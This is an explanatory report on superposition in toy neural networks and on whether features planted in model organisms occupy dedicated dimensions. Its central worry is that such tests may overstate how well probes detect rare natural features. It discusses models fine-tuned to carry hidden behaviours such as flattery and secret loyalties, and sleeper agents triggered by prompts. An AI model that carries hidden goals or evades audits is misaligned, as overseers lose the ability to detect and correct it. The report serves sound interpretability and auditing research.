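# Importance, sparsity and superposition of features planted in neural networks

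## What is a planted feature, and why might it be stored differently from a natural one?

A planted feature is a property or behaviour that researchers deliberately train into a neural network, so that they know in advance that it is there. Planted features serve as test cases for interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a network has learned by examining its internal workings. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model trained on ordinary text, so a researcher who claims to have found a representation of deception in one has little to check the claim against. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an obstacle to validating interpretability methods. Planting a feature provides a known answer to check against, but the feature may not be stored in the same way as a natural one, which the network learns from ordinary training without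 anyone aiming for it. Small mathematical models of how networks allocate limited space among features make this concern fairly precise.

### Features as directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and a list of m activations is a vector in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in these activations, such as "the text is in French".

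Much interpretability research assumes that every feature has its own direction in this space. When feature i is active with value xᵢ, the network adds the vector xᵢWᵢ to the activations, where Wᵢ is the feature's direction. When several features are active, their vectors add up to x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … Most of the theory below comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), who regard this assumption as a substantive claim that needs evidence. In their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) mention exceptions to it: quantities that vary along curves and concepts that span several dimensions.

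Where the assumption holds, one can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector and the feature direction, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. If the direction has length one and no other active feature overlaps with it, the dot product is exactly xᵢ. Two directions have no overlap when they are orthogonal (at right angles), so their dot product is zero.

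A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so a plane has room for two. If a weighted sum of nonzero, mutually orthogonal vectors equals zero, then its dot product with any one of them is also zero. Only that vector's own term remains in the dot product, so its weight must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, and an m-dimensional space contains at most m linearly independent vectors.

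### Superposition and interference

Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. It causes interference, which is the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features with overlapping directions. For example, two features can be represented on a sheet of paper by arrows at right angles, but no third arrow on the sheet is at right angles to both. Three arrows of length one are spaced most evenly when they are 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of any two is then −1/2. If the first feature is active with value 1 and the others are absent, a reading along the second arrow should give 0 but gives −1/2.

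When there are more directions than dimensions, no arrangement removes all the overlap. Shi and colleagues use a classical result to show that, for n directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared dot products summed over all ordered pairs of different directions are at least n(n − m)/m. The three arrows have six such pairs, each with a squared dot product of 1/4, so their total is 3/2, which is exactly the minimum.

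If features never take negative values, a network can reduce this error by setting every negative reading to zero, which removes the false −1/2. The readings are then correct as long as only one feature is active at a time. When two features are active at value 1, each reads as 1/2. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the activation vector is zero, so this input can't be distinguished from an empty one. The error from superposition therefore depends on how often features are active together, which is seldom for rare features.

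A neuron, here meaning one entry of the activation list, can respond to several features without superposition. Rotating the right-pointing and up-pointing arrows together by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the arrows stay at right angles, so each feature can still be read without interference. A feature has a dedicated dimension when its direction is orthogonal to every other feature's direction, whether or not it has a neuron to itself.

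### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied the trade between storing more features and suffering more interference in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n feature values, which the researchers generate at random. Each xᵢ is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The number S is the sparsity, and the density p = 1 − S is the probability that a feature is active. The network squeezes the n values into a hidden vector h with only m entries, m being smaller than n, and then tries to restore them:

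h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of numbers with m rows and n columns, and its column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, the same table with rows and columns exchanged, gives the dot product of h with every feature direction. The list b holds one adjustable constant per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The product WᵀW captures all the geometry of the feature directions, since its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of Wᵢ and Wⱼ. The diagonal entries show how strongly each feature is recovered, and the other entries show potential interference between features. A slightly negative b removes small false positive readings but also shrinks true ones.

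Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where the outer sum runs over the inputs. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, the weight that errors on it carry in the loss. In one of the first experiments, with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the researchers set Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, so that each feature counted 30 per cent less than the one before. A language model has no such list of weights in its training loss. There, the importance of a feature can only mean how much worse the model predicts text when it gets the feature wrong.

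Because this model has a ReLU, the trained network may ignore a feature, store it in superposition or give it a dedicated dimension, depending on sparsity and importance. A purely linear model would keep only the m most important features, since storing more would never reduce its loss.

The smallest case shows why density matters. Shi and colleagues take two features that are either off (0) or on (1), independently and each with probability p of being on, and store them in a single dimension as h = x₁ − x₂. h is positive when only the first is on and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, which happens with probability p². Then h is 0 and both are read as off, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always reading the second as off gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p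 is below 1/2, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller.

### Capacity

Between ignoring a feature and giving it a whole dimension lies a range of partial shares. Elhage and colleagues measure the share of feature i by

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the feature direction, Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features including i itself. They call this number dimensionality. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the same quantity under the name capacity and read it as the fraction of a dimension that the feature holds. It lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all features together cannot exceed m.

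If Wᵢ is orthogonal to every other direction, the only nonzero term in the denominator is j = i, which equals ‖Wᵢ‖², so the capacity is 1. An antipodal pair is two features stored in exactly opposite directions, W₂ = −W₁, like the two in one dimension above. If both have length one, the denominator is 1 + 1 and each feature has capacity 1/2. The three arrows on the sheet of paper each have capacity 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, for a total of 2, the number of dimensions available. A feature that the network doesn't store has a direction of length zero and, by convention, a capacity of 0.

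Planting a feature may well change the length of its vector, which can affect its capacity. An orthogonal feature has capacity 1 whatever its length, but when features share a dimension, the longer vector has the larger share. If one member of an antipodal pair has length 3 and the other length 1, their capacities are 9/10 and 1/10. Shi and colleagues stress that capacity describes only geometry and implies nothing about the accuracy of a particular reader or whether the network uses the feature.

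### How researchers plant a feature

The most direct way to plant a feature is to add a term to the training loss that acts on the network's activations. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first computes a list of human-named concepts, c = φ(x), and then predicts its output from them, y = ψ(c). One loss term pulls c towards labels supplied by people or other models, and another rewards correct outputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) applies a version of this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model trained with a library of over 33,000 concepts.

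Gupta and colleagues supervise computations in much smaller networks. During training, they replace a component's activation with the one it would have had on another input, and penalise the network unless its output changes as it would under a prescribed algorithm. They also penalise it if components outside the algorithm affect the output. The resulting networks have a known mechanism, but each performs a single task and, as the researchers acknowledge, has too few features to show superposition. They are therefore of little help in comparing a planted feature with natural features in superposition.

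Other researchers fine-tune a finished language model, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of data. They may use demonstrations, which are conversations where an assistant displays the intended behaviour, or synthetic documents, which are machine-written texts that say the model has the behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) use both in *AuditBench* to build 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. For each behaviour, they generate either 3,000 demonstrations, mixed with 3,000 general conversations, or 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model showed the behaviour.

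A model organism is a model trained to show a known unusual behaviour so that researchers can study it, by analogy with fruit flies and mice in biology. Training is called narrow fine-tuning when the additional data all concern one topic or behaviour. Narrow fine-tuning gives researchers less control than supervising internal states does. They know which behaviour they put in, but the loss depends only on the text that the model produces or predicts, so it doesn't specify a direction for the behaviour.

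### The conjecture

Researchers use tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders to look for features in activations. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled examples to read a named property from activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a direction is active and try to name the feature it represents.

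Both tools work more easily when the target feature has its own dimension, and the toy model gives a reason to expect that planted features do. Planting raises a feature's density: half of all conversations in the demonstration data of Sheshadri and colleagues show the behaviour, whereas a natural feature of practical interest, such as an intention to deceive, may be active in a tiny fraction of ordinary text. Planting plausibly raises importance as well. When researchers supervise internal states, they write the feature into the loss themselves. In narrow fine-tuning, the model can already handle ordinary language, so much of what remains for it to learn concerns the new behaviour. The conjecture is that planted features get their own dimensions, with capacity near 1, because they are dense and carry a high weight in the loss, while rare natural features share dimensions and interfere with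 one another.

If the conjecture is right, tests on planted features overstate how well interpretability methods find rare natural ones. A probe that reads a planted loyalty almost without error would make more errors on a loyalty that arose by itself, because of interference that doesn't affect the planted one. An auditor who searches a model for harmful tendencies, finds none, and trusts the result because the method worked on model organisms could therefore clear a model that has them.

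The worry that planting makes features too easy to find predates this geometric version of it. In 2024 Anthropic built probes for sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probes worked well because the models represented the coming misbehaviour "linearly" and "with high salience", and the company left open whether naturally deceptive models would do the same. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) presents the traces left by finetuning as a limitation of model organisms as realistic case studies. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) argue that scores on model organisms carry over to other models only if training does not make the embedded behaviours unrealistically easy to find.

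However, the toy model may not apply to planted features. It learns all its features together from a random start, whereas fine-tuning adds a behaviour to a network whose dimensions are already in use. A short fine-tuning run may not displace the existing features. A behaviour can also be dense in the fine-tuning data but rare across all the model's training data. Elhage and colleagues consider it "very unclear" what to generalise from their networks to real ones.

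A planted feature could also be easy to detect without having a dedicated dimension. Its vector may be long enough to stand out even though there is as much interference as usual. Or fine-tuning may have shifted the activations by a constant amount on every input, relevant or not. Researchers can detect such a shift by averaging the activation difference (the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's on the same input) over many unrelated texts. A constant shift can reveal what the training was about, but it does not indicate when the behaviour is active, because it is present on every input. A long vector or a constant shift would make a test on planted features too easy, and either can occur without the low overlap with other features that the conjecture predicts.

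## When does a toy model give a feature a dimension of its own?

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, whether a feature gets its own dimension depends on its density, its importance and the other features that compete with it for space.

### Twenty features in five dimensions

Elhage and colleagues began with the 20 features and 5 dimensions described above. They trained several networks, giving all features within a network the same density and lowering that density from one network to the next. For comparison, they also trained a linear model, which has no ReLU. They recorded two numbers for each feature i. The first is the length ‖Wᵢ‖, which is about 1 if the network stores the feature fully and 0 if it does not store it at all. The second is the sum of (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)² over all other features j, which measures how much they overlap with feature i. This sum is 0 if feature i has a dimension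 of its own. If it is 1 or more, the other features together can produce as strong a reading along direction i as feature i itself.

When all features were always active, the ReLU network gave the five most important ones a dimension each and did not store the rest, as the linear model did at every density. Its bias was zero for the five stored features and equalled the feature's average value, which is the best constant guess, for each of the other fifteen.

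At lower densities, the ReLU networks stored more than five features. The less important features entered superposition first, in antipodal pairs, while the most important ones kept dimensions of their own. In the sparsest networks, every feature was in superposition, even the most important one, whose weight in the loss is nearly 900 times that of the least important. Networks with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importance 0.9ⁱ went through the same sequence.

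In the networks with 5 features and 2 dimensions, high importance delays the sharing of dimensions as features become sparser, but does not prevent it. When the features are always active, the two most important ones have a dimension each and the other three are not represented. At density 0.2, the four most important features form two antipodal pairs, so the top two no longer have dimensions of their own. At density 0.1, all five features form a pentagon.

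All this applies only when a model has fewer dimensions than features. A replication, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), included a control with as many dimensions as features, in which every feature had its own dimension at all seven sparsity levels tested. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74 per cent of the features were in superposition at a sparsity of only 0.3.

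### Feature benefit against interference

Elhage and colleagues explain the difference between the linear and the ReLU model by splitting the loss into two parts. For a linear network they adapt an earlier analysis and get, roughly,

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features, a gain the researchers call the feature benefit. The second sum is the interference. Suppose a single dimension already holds one feature with W₁ = 1, and the network adds an equally important second feature with W₂ = −c. The first sum becomes (1 − c²)² and the second 2c², for a total of 1 + c⁴. Any nonzero c increases the loss, so the linear model leaves the second feature out.

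For the ReLU model, the researchers sort the inputs by how many features are active:

L = Sⁿ L₀ + (1 − S) Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿ Lₙ

Here Lₖ collects the loss from inputs with exactly k active features. When features are rare, the first two terms dominate. L₀ only penalises positive biases, because on an empty input a positive bias produces a false reading. If the single active feature has value 1, L₁ becomes

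Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

This loss has the same two parts as the linear loss, but the interference is now inside a ReLU. If Wⱼ · Wᵢ is negative and the bias is not positive, the ReLU outputs 0, which is correct for the inactive feature j. Negative interference therefore adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active at a time. With a slightly negative bias, the ReLU also removes small positive interference.

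An antipodal pair therefore has errors only when both features are active. If the first has value 0.8 and the second 0.3, the hidden value is 0.5, so the readings are 0.5 and 0 and each is off by 0.3. Features are active together much more often as density rises. With 20 independent features, about nine in ten non-empty inputs contain exactly one active feature at density 0.01, but only about three in ten do at density 0.1.

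### Two features in one dimension

In the 20-feature networks, many features change their arrangement at once. To isolate a single feature, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. The first feature had importance 1, and they varied the importance of the second, "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the density of both features from 1 to 0.01. At each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine.

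They also calculated the loss of three arrangements directly. W = [1, 0] ignores the extra feature, W = [0, 1] gives it the dimension and ignores the first, and W = [1, −1] stores both as an antipodal pair. Plotting the best arrangement for each combination of importance and density gives a phase diagram, like the charts that show at which temperatures and pressures water is ice, liquid or steam. The trained networks and the calculation agreed on the main pattern. Superposition appeared only when the features were sparse, and the best arrangement switched abruptly at certain boundaries. At a boundary, the loss curves of two arrangements cross, so a tiny change in importance or density makes a quite different arrangement the best one.

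### A planted feature against a natural one

The diagrams give both features the same density, but a planted feature may be much denser than the natural feature it competes with. The comparison below and its later variations are this report's own calculations. A planted feature with density p and importance I competes for one dimension with a natural feature of density q and importance 1. The two features are active independently, and their values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when active. The network has no bias, and every stored vector has length one.

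If the network drops the natural feature (W = [1, 0]), it always outputs 0 for that feature. The average of x² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the expected loss is q/3.

If the network stores both features, with W = [1, −1], it makes errors only when both are active, which happens with probability pq. When x₁ is larger, the readings are x₁ − x₂ and 0, so each is off by x₂. When x₂ is larger, each is off by x₁. Both errors therefore equal the smaller value, whose square averages 1/6. The expected loss is pq/6 for the natural feature and pqI/6 for the planted one, for a total of pq(1 + I)/6.

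The planted feature gets the dimension to itself when dropping the natural feature is cheaper than sharing:

q/3 < pq(1 + I)/6, or I > 2/p − 1

Dropping the planted feature instead would give a loss of pI/3. Above the threshold, pI is larger than 2 − p and therefore larger than q, so this third option is worse than dropping the natural feature.

| Density p of the planted feature | Importance I it must exceed |
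|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 199 |

The density q of the natural feature has cancelled out because, under both arrangements, errors occur only on inputs where that feature is active, so making it rarer lowers both losses in proportion. The planted feature is active on only a fraction p of those inputs. If p is small, the two features rarely collide, and sharing the dimension represents the natural feature with almost no error. The planted feature must then have a very large weight before its few collisions outweigh that gain. A behaviour triggered by a rare phrase, say on one input in a hundred, would need about 200 times the weight of its competitor, while a style that shows in every reply would need hardly any extra weight.

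For fine-tuned models, it is hard to know which density to use. Half of the conversations in Sheshadri and colleagues' demonstration data show the behaviour, which suggests p = 0.5 and a threshold of 3. If the density should also count all the ordinary text the model must handle, in which the behaviour never appears, p is far smaller and the threshold far higher.

In the phase diagram, both features have the same density p. Sharing is best when I is between p/(2 − p) and (2 − p)/p. This range contains only I = 1 at p = 1, runs from 1/3 to 3 at p = 0.5, and below a density of about 0.18 covers all the values from 0.1 to 10 that Elhage and colleagues tried. The factor 1/p doesn't depend on the values being uniformly distributed either. For features that are either on or off, the same steps give a threshold of 1/p − 1.

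### When other features can do the sharing

In one dimension, the planted feature can have space to itself only if the network drops the natural feature. With more dimensions, two natural features can pair up in one and leave another free. Elhage and colleagues made a second phase diagram for three features in two dimensions, again varying the importance of one extra feature relative to the other two. Their calculation covered four arrangements: the network drops the extra feature, drops one of the others, pairs the extra feature with one of the others, or pairs the other two and gives the extra feature a dimension of its own. The forum post *toy models of superposition simplified by hand* works through the last arrangement for a feature that matters more than its two neighbours.

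The arithmetic above also applies when the extra feature is the planted one and the two natural features each have density q and importance 1. If the natural features share a dimension, the loss is q²/3. If the planted feature shares with one of them, the loss is pq(1 + I)/6. Giving the planted feature its own dimension therefore produces the lower loss when I exceeds 2q/p − 1.

Now the densities matter only relative to each other. If all three features are equally dense, the threshold is 1, so the planted feature only has to be the most important, however rare all three are. If it is ten times denser than the natural features, the threshold is negative and almost any importance is enough. If it is ten times rarer, it needs a weight above 19. The very high figures in the table therefore apply where a natural feature would otherwise be lost. Where the natural features can share a dimension,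 the planted feature has a large advantage if it is denser than they are. Scherlis and colleagues replace these case-by-case comparisons with a general rule for dividing capacity among many features.

Elhage and colleagues left one arrangement out of their calculation, the triangle in which all three features overlap. Including it doesn't change the result for rare features in a model without a bias. For three equally important features of small density p, the triangle gives a loss of about 3p²/8, slightly more than the p²/3 when two features share a dimension and the third has its own.

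### Polygons and unequal neighbours

Larger networks use several such arrangements side by side. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important, equally dense features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the space per stored feature stayed at half a dimension because the networks filled up with antipodal pairs. The researchers had expected it to fall smoothly as the features became sparser. The capacities of individual features clustered at a few values: 3/4 for features at the corners of a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for a pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a twisted, cube-like solid called a square antiprism. Different groups were orthogonal, so features interfered only with others in their own group. The researchers suspect that these neat shapes are partly peculiar to their model.

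Very sparse features can also spread out without forming such groups. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a network stored all 160 features with sparsity 0.99 in 20 dimensions, with each feature overlapping slightly with very many others. Each had a capacity of about 0.08, so a classification by capacity would have counted all of them as missing.

Elhage and colleagues returned to 5 equally important features in 2 dimensions and varied the density of one. When all five have density 0.05, they form a regular pentagon. As one feature became denser, the other four moved away from it, because overlap with a feature that is active more often causes errors more often. The pentagon stretched smoothly, and the denser feature got a larger share of the plane.

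As the feature became sparser than its neighbours, they moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than they were, the pentagon gave way to a different arrangement, in which the four denser features formed two antipodal pairs at right angles and the network no longer represented the rare one. The change again occurred where the loss curves of the two arrangements crossed. A feature's share of a dimension can therefore change gradually over some range of density and then jump.

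Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found the same advantage for frequent features in networks with 10,000 features of equal importance. Density fell as a power of the feature's rank, with an exponent of 0.2, so the most frequent feature was active about six times as often as the rarest. Networks too narrow to store every feature tended to store the frequent ones and drop the rare ones. Among the stored features, the more frequent ones occupied more of the space and received less interference.

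Their frequent features also had slightly shorter vectors. A feature with a lot of interference needs a negative bias to filter out the noise, and a longer vector to compensate for the bias lowering its true readings. A feature with less interference needs a smaller bias and a shorter vector. In this model, planting a dense feature would therefore reduce its overlap with others without making it larger. Guo and colleagues' mathematical account of the effect is quantitative only for small differences in density, and it predicts a larger share of a dimension, not a whole one. They also show that for rare, equally important features, it is never best to give m features dedicated dimensions and drop the rest, for the same reason that sharing was better in the earlier example of two on-or-off features.

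### Importance without density, and density without importance

These experiments varied either importance or density between features and held the other fixed. *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models* (Jain, 2024), a forum post, varied both in networks with 5 features and 2 dimensions, training eight networks from different random starts for each combination. When the most important features were also the densest, they got dedicated dimensions, and the less important features shared dimensions or were not represented. When the most important features were the sparsest, no feature had a dedicated dimension in any run. Random densities produced a mixture of the two results. Importance alone was not enough to give a feature its own dimension, as expected from the 1/p in the threshold.

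High density alone did not guarantee a feature its own dimension either. When Jain made all features equally important and varied only their density, the networks dropped the few densest features. This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, and Jain had no explanation for it. A commenter on the post suggested that the network relies on the bias alone for features that are nearly always active. By Guo and colleagues' formula, dropping a feature adds only its variance to the loss when the bias is learned, because the network can output the feature's average instead of 0.

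For values between 0 and 1, the loss from dropping a feature is q/3 − q²/4 instead of q/3. This loss peaks at q = 2/3 and then falls, so dropping a feature that is always active adds a loss of 1/12, the same as dropping one that is active a third of the time. Storing the always-active feature would interfere with every overlapping feature on every input. Jain objects that the effect did not appear when importance varied, so the bias may be only part of the answer. Guo and colleagues studied thousands of features with fairly small differences in density, where each feature is active on very few inputs and a bias has little effect.

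The bias also changes the result of the two-feature example, where q cancelled out. If the network can output the average of the natural feature after dropping it, the threshold becomes (2 − 3q/2)/p − 1. For a planted feature of density 0.1, this gives 18.85 against a natural feature of density 0.01, almost the same as before, but 11.5 against one of density 0.5. The simple formula is therefore a good approximation for rare natural features, the ones an auditor would worry about. At the extreme, a planted feature that is always active at the same value has no variance, so a bias can reproduce it exactly and the network doesn't need a direction for it.

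### Features that occur together

So far every feature was active independently of the others. In real text, flattery tends to occur with praise and exclamation marks, and a planted behaviour with the topic of its training data. Elhage and colleagues simulated such links by making some features always active together. The networks tended to put these features at right angles, since they would otherwise interfere often. With 10 dimensions and two sets of ten features, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, while the two sets overlapped. Features that were never active together tended to take opposite directions, which let them share a dimension without interfering.

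A test on a narrow range of inputs can miss overlap between features. If the test data activate only one of the two sets, each of the ten features in that set can be read almost without interference, though none has a dedicated dimension. A planted feature might look just as clean on texts about its fine-tuning topic and still overlap with features that occur only in other texts.

When the networks had too few dimensions to place linked features at right angles, they placed them side by side. At higher densities, they merged the features. For two merged features a and b, the network stores only the combination (a + b)/√2 and loses the difference. A probe for one would then also respond to the other.

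Importance can also depend on context. Suppose that errors on one feature matter only in legal texts and errors on another only in recipes, while both features are active equally often in both kinds of text. The two features can't share a dimension without adding much to the loss, because the unimportant feature is still active in each kind of text and distorts the reading of the important one. If activity doesn't depend on context, the expected loss contains only each feature's average importance. Sharing adds little to the loss only when the features are active in different contexts. So if fine-tuning rewards a behaviour only in certain conversations, the importance to use in the threshold is an average over all inputs on which the feature is active.

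### How far the comparison holds

The two-feature example compares only three arrangements, and a network can learn others. For example, it can keep the antipodal pair but shorten the natural feature's vector, which reduces the damage to the planted feature. At p = 0.01, a length of about 0.6 keeps sharing worthwhile until I reaches roughly 230 instead of 199, so the thresholds in the table are somewhat too low for rare planted features.

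In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, calculated the loss for every possible pair of weights in the two-feature network without a bias. The best weights were often close to one of the three arrangements but moved smoothly between some of them, which blurs part of the boundary in the phase diagram. He also found an arrangement that the original calculation had missed. When both features are dense and important, the network can give them nearly the same direction, W₁ ≈ W₂ ≈ 1/√2, and output their average for each. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime.

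For two always-active features of equal importance, this arrangement has a loss of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for either sharing antipodally or dropping one. Dense features therefore do not automatically get dimensions of their own in this model, and the first row of the table is the least reliable. But the advantage comes from the missing bias. If the network can learn a bias, dropping a feature also gives a loss of 1/12.

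The results also depend on the activation function and the loss. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the phase diagrams and reported in another comment that they look quite different when another function replaces the ReLU. The toy loss penalises false readings of inactive features as heavily as errors on active ones. *Alternative models of superposition*, a tentative forum post based on about 30 hours of work, uses a loss that counts only errors on active features, and its networks fit dozens of features into two dimensions. A language model's loss has no separate term for either kind of error, so the toy results cannot establish how strongly interference pushes features apart in a language model.

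Finally, training may not reach the best arrangement. Shi and colleagues point out that the measured phase diagrams show the arrangements that training reached. McGrath found combinations of density and importance for which the loss has two minima, so a network can settle in the worse one. Elhage and colleagues had to train each of their pentagon networks several times and keep the best result, because gradually adjusting the weights rarely turns one shape into another.

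Neubauer and Assis examined this dependence on the starting point in networks with 6 equally important features and 2 dimensions. They used 200 random seeds at each level of sparsity, with two kinds of starting position. Networks that started from random positions often ended with one or more features missing, which seemed to be the main reason for their worse results. More surprisingly, on the densest data some networks gave a single feature an entire dimension and packed the other five into the remaining one, although nothing in the data favoured that feature. Their error was about as low as that of the best symmetrical arrangement. The networks seemed to get stuck in this arrangement when one of the biases happened to start out large.

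A feature can get its own dimension simply because of the weights training started from. For a feature planted by fine-tuning, those starting weights may matter more than the feature's density and importance.

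## How much more must a feature matter to win a whole dimension?

The examples with two or three features compare a handful of arrangements. A layer of a language model may hold thousands of features, far too many for such a comparison. Scherlis and colleagues instead treat capacity as a limited total to divide among the features, and ask which division gives the lowest loss.

### A budget of dimensions

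Let N be the number of features and D the number of dimensions. As noted earlier, the capacities Cᵢ add up to at most D. The proof starts from row i of WᵀW, which contains the dot products of direction i with every direction. After scaling this row to length one, the square of its i-th entry is Cᵢ. All N rows lie in a subspace with at most D dimensions, so Cᵢ is at most the squared length of the projection onto that subspace of the unit vector along the i-th coordinate axis. These N squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most D.

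In trained toy networks, the features' total capacity is often close to its limit, the number of dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports a total capacity about equal to the number of dimensions in a set of 3,200 runs with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions and sparsity from 0 to 0.99. But the 160 very sparse features mentioned earlier, with a capacity of about 0.08 each, have a total capacity of only about 13 in 20 dimensions.

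If moving a little capacity from one partly represented feature to another lowers the loss, the original division was not the best one. At the optimum, a small increment of capacity must therefore reduce the loss equally for every partly represented feature. A feature gets a whole dimension if even its last increment reduces the loss by more than this shared amount, and no capacity if its first increment reduces the loss by less. The argument assumes that more capacity never increases the loss and that every permitted division can be achieved by some set of directions. Scherlis and colleagues prove the second assumption.

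Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that each added unit of capacity reduces the loss by less than the one before. With increasing returns, the feature that already has more capacity gains more from the next unit, so shifting capacity to it keeps reducing the loss until the other feature has none.

### Kurtosis decides whether sharing pays

To calculate the returns, Scherlis and colleagues use a model that computes something from its features instead of restoring them. The target is a single number,

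y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has D neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and it adds up their outputs and a bias:

ỹ = ‖Wx‖² + b = Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xᵢxⱼ + b

If there were as many neurons as features, each neuron could compute one term of the target. When there are fewer neurons than features, some directions overlap, and the output contains products xᵢxⱼ that are absent from the target. For example, a neuron that computes (x₁ + x₂)² produces the unwanted term 2x₁x₂, which is nonzero only when both features are active.

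The researchers show that, with the best bias, the expected squared error is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The kurtosis of the features, k, is the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x². It is high when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally large. A normal distribution has k = 3. If a feature is active with probability p and then takes the value a or −a with equal probability, the average of x⁴ is pa⁴ and the average of x² is pa², so k = pa⁴/(pa²)² = 1/p. If its active values are spread uniformly between −a and a, k is 9/(5p). Rare features therefore have high kurtosis. A higher k increases the loss from an error in a feature's own coefficient but doesn't change the loss from interference.

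The squared overlaps in the second sum can be rewritten in terms of capacity, because Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)², including j = i, equals ‖Wᵢ‖⁴/Cᵢ. Once each vector has its best length for a given capacity, the reduction in loss per extra unit of capacity is

2 [(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

If k is above 3, this value falls as capacity increases, because the denominator grows with Cᵢ. At k = 100, the first increment of capacity is worth about 2,450 times as much as the last, so it helps to spread capacity over many features. The value rises with capacity if k is below 3 and is constant if k is exactly 3. In both cases, it is optimal to give the D features with the highest vᵢ a dimension each and drop the others. At exactly 3, features tied in importance can also share dimensions without changing the loss. The threshold k = 3 corresponds to p = 1/3 for features of fixed magnitude and p = 0.6 for features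 whose active values are uniformly distributed.

When k is above 3, the expression in square brackets has the same value, λ, for every partly represented feature. At a capacity of 1 it equals vᵢ, so a feature gets a whole dimension if vᵢ is above λ. At a capacity of 0 it equals (k − 1)vᵢ/2, so the network doesn't represent the feature if vᵢ is below 2λ/(k − 1). At k = 100, the features that share dimensions can differ in importance by a factor of almost 50.

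Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with 6 features and 3 neurons, and the measured capacities followed the calculated phase diagram. Replacing the squares with ReLU or GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU, gave the same general pattern. Dense features jumped from no capacity to a whole dimension, while sparse ones made the transition gradually. Shi and colleagues caution that the kurtosis threshold describes the optimum of this objective, so it may not apply to other losses or to networks that don't reach the optimum in training.

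### The price of a dimension

Now let one feature have importance V and the other N − 1 importance 1. The first feature gets a whole dimension when

V ≥ (k − 1)(N − 1) / [(k − 3)(D − 1) + 2(N − 1)]

For large k, this threshold approaches (N − 1)/(D − 1). A shared feature's capacity is then nearly proportional to its importance, so a feature gets a whole dimension when it matters as much as all the features in an average dimension combined.

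For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the threshold for V is about 8.5 at k = 100 and about 10 in the limit. The required advantage is larger when measured in loss, because V is a coefficient in the target and the loss squares the error. Leaving out a feature adds (k − 1)V² to the loss, so leaving out a feature at the threshold adds about 72 times as much as leaving out one of the others at k = 100, and about 100 times as much in the limit.

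The threshold V for 10,000 features depends on the number of dimensions as follows:

| Dimensions D | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Limit for large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 33 | 84 | 101 |

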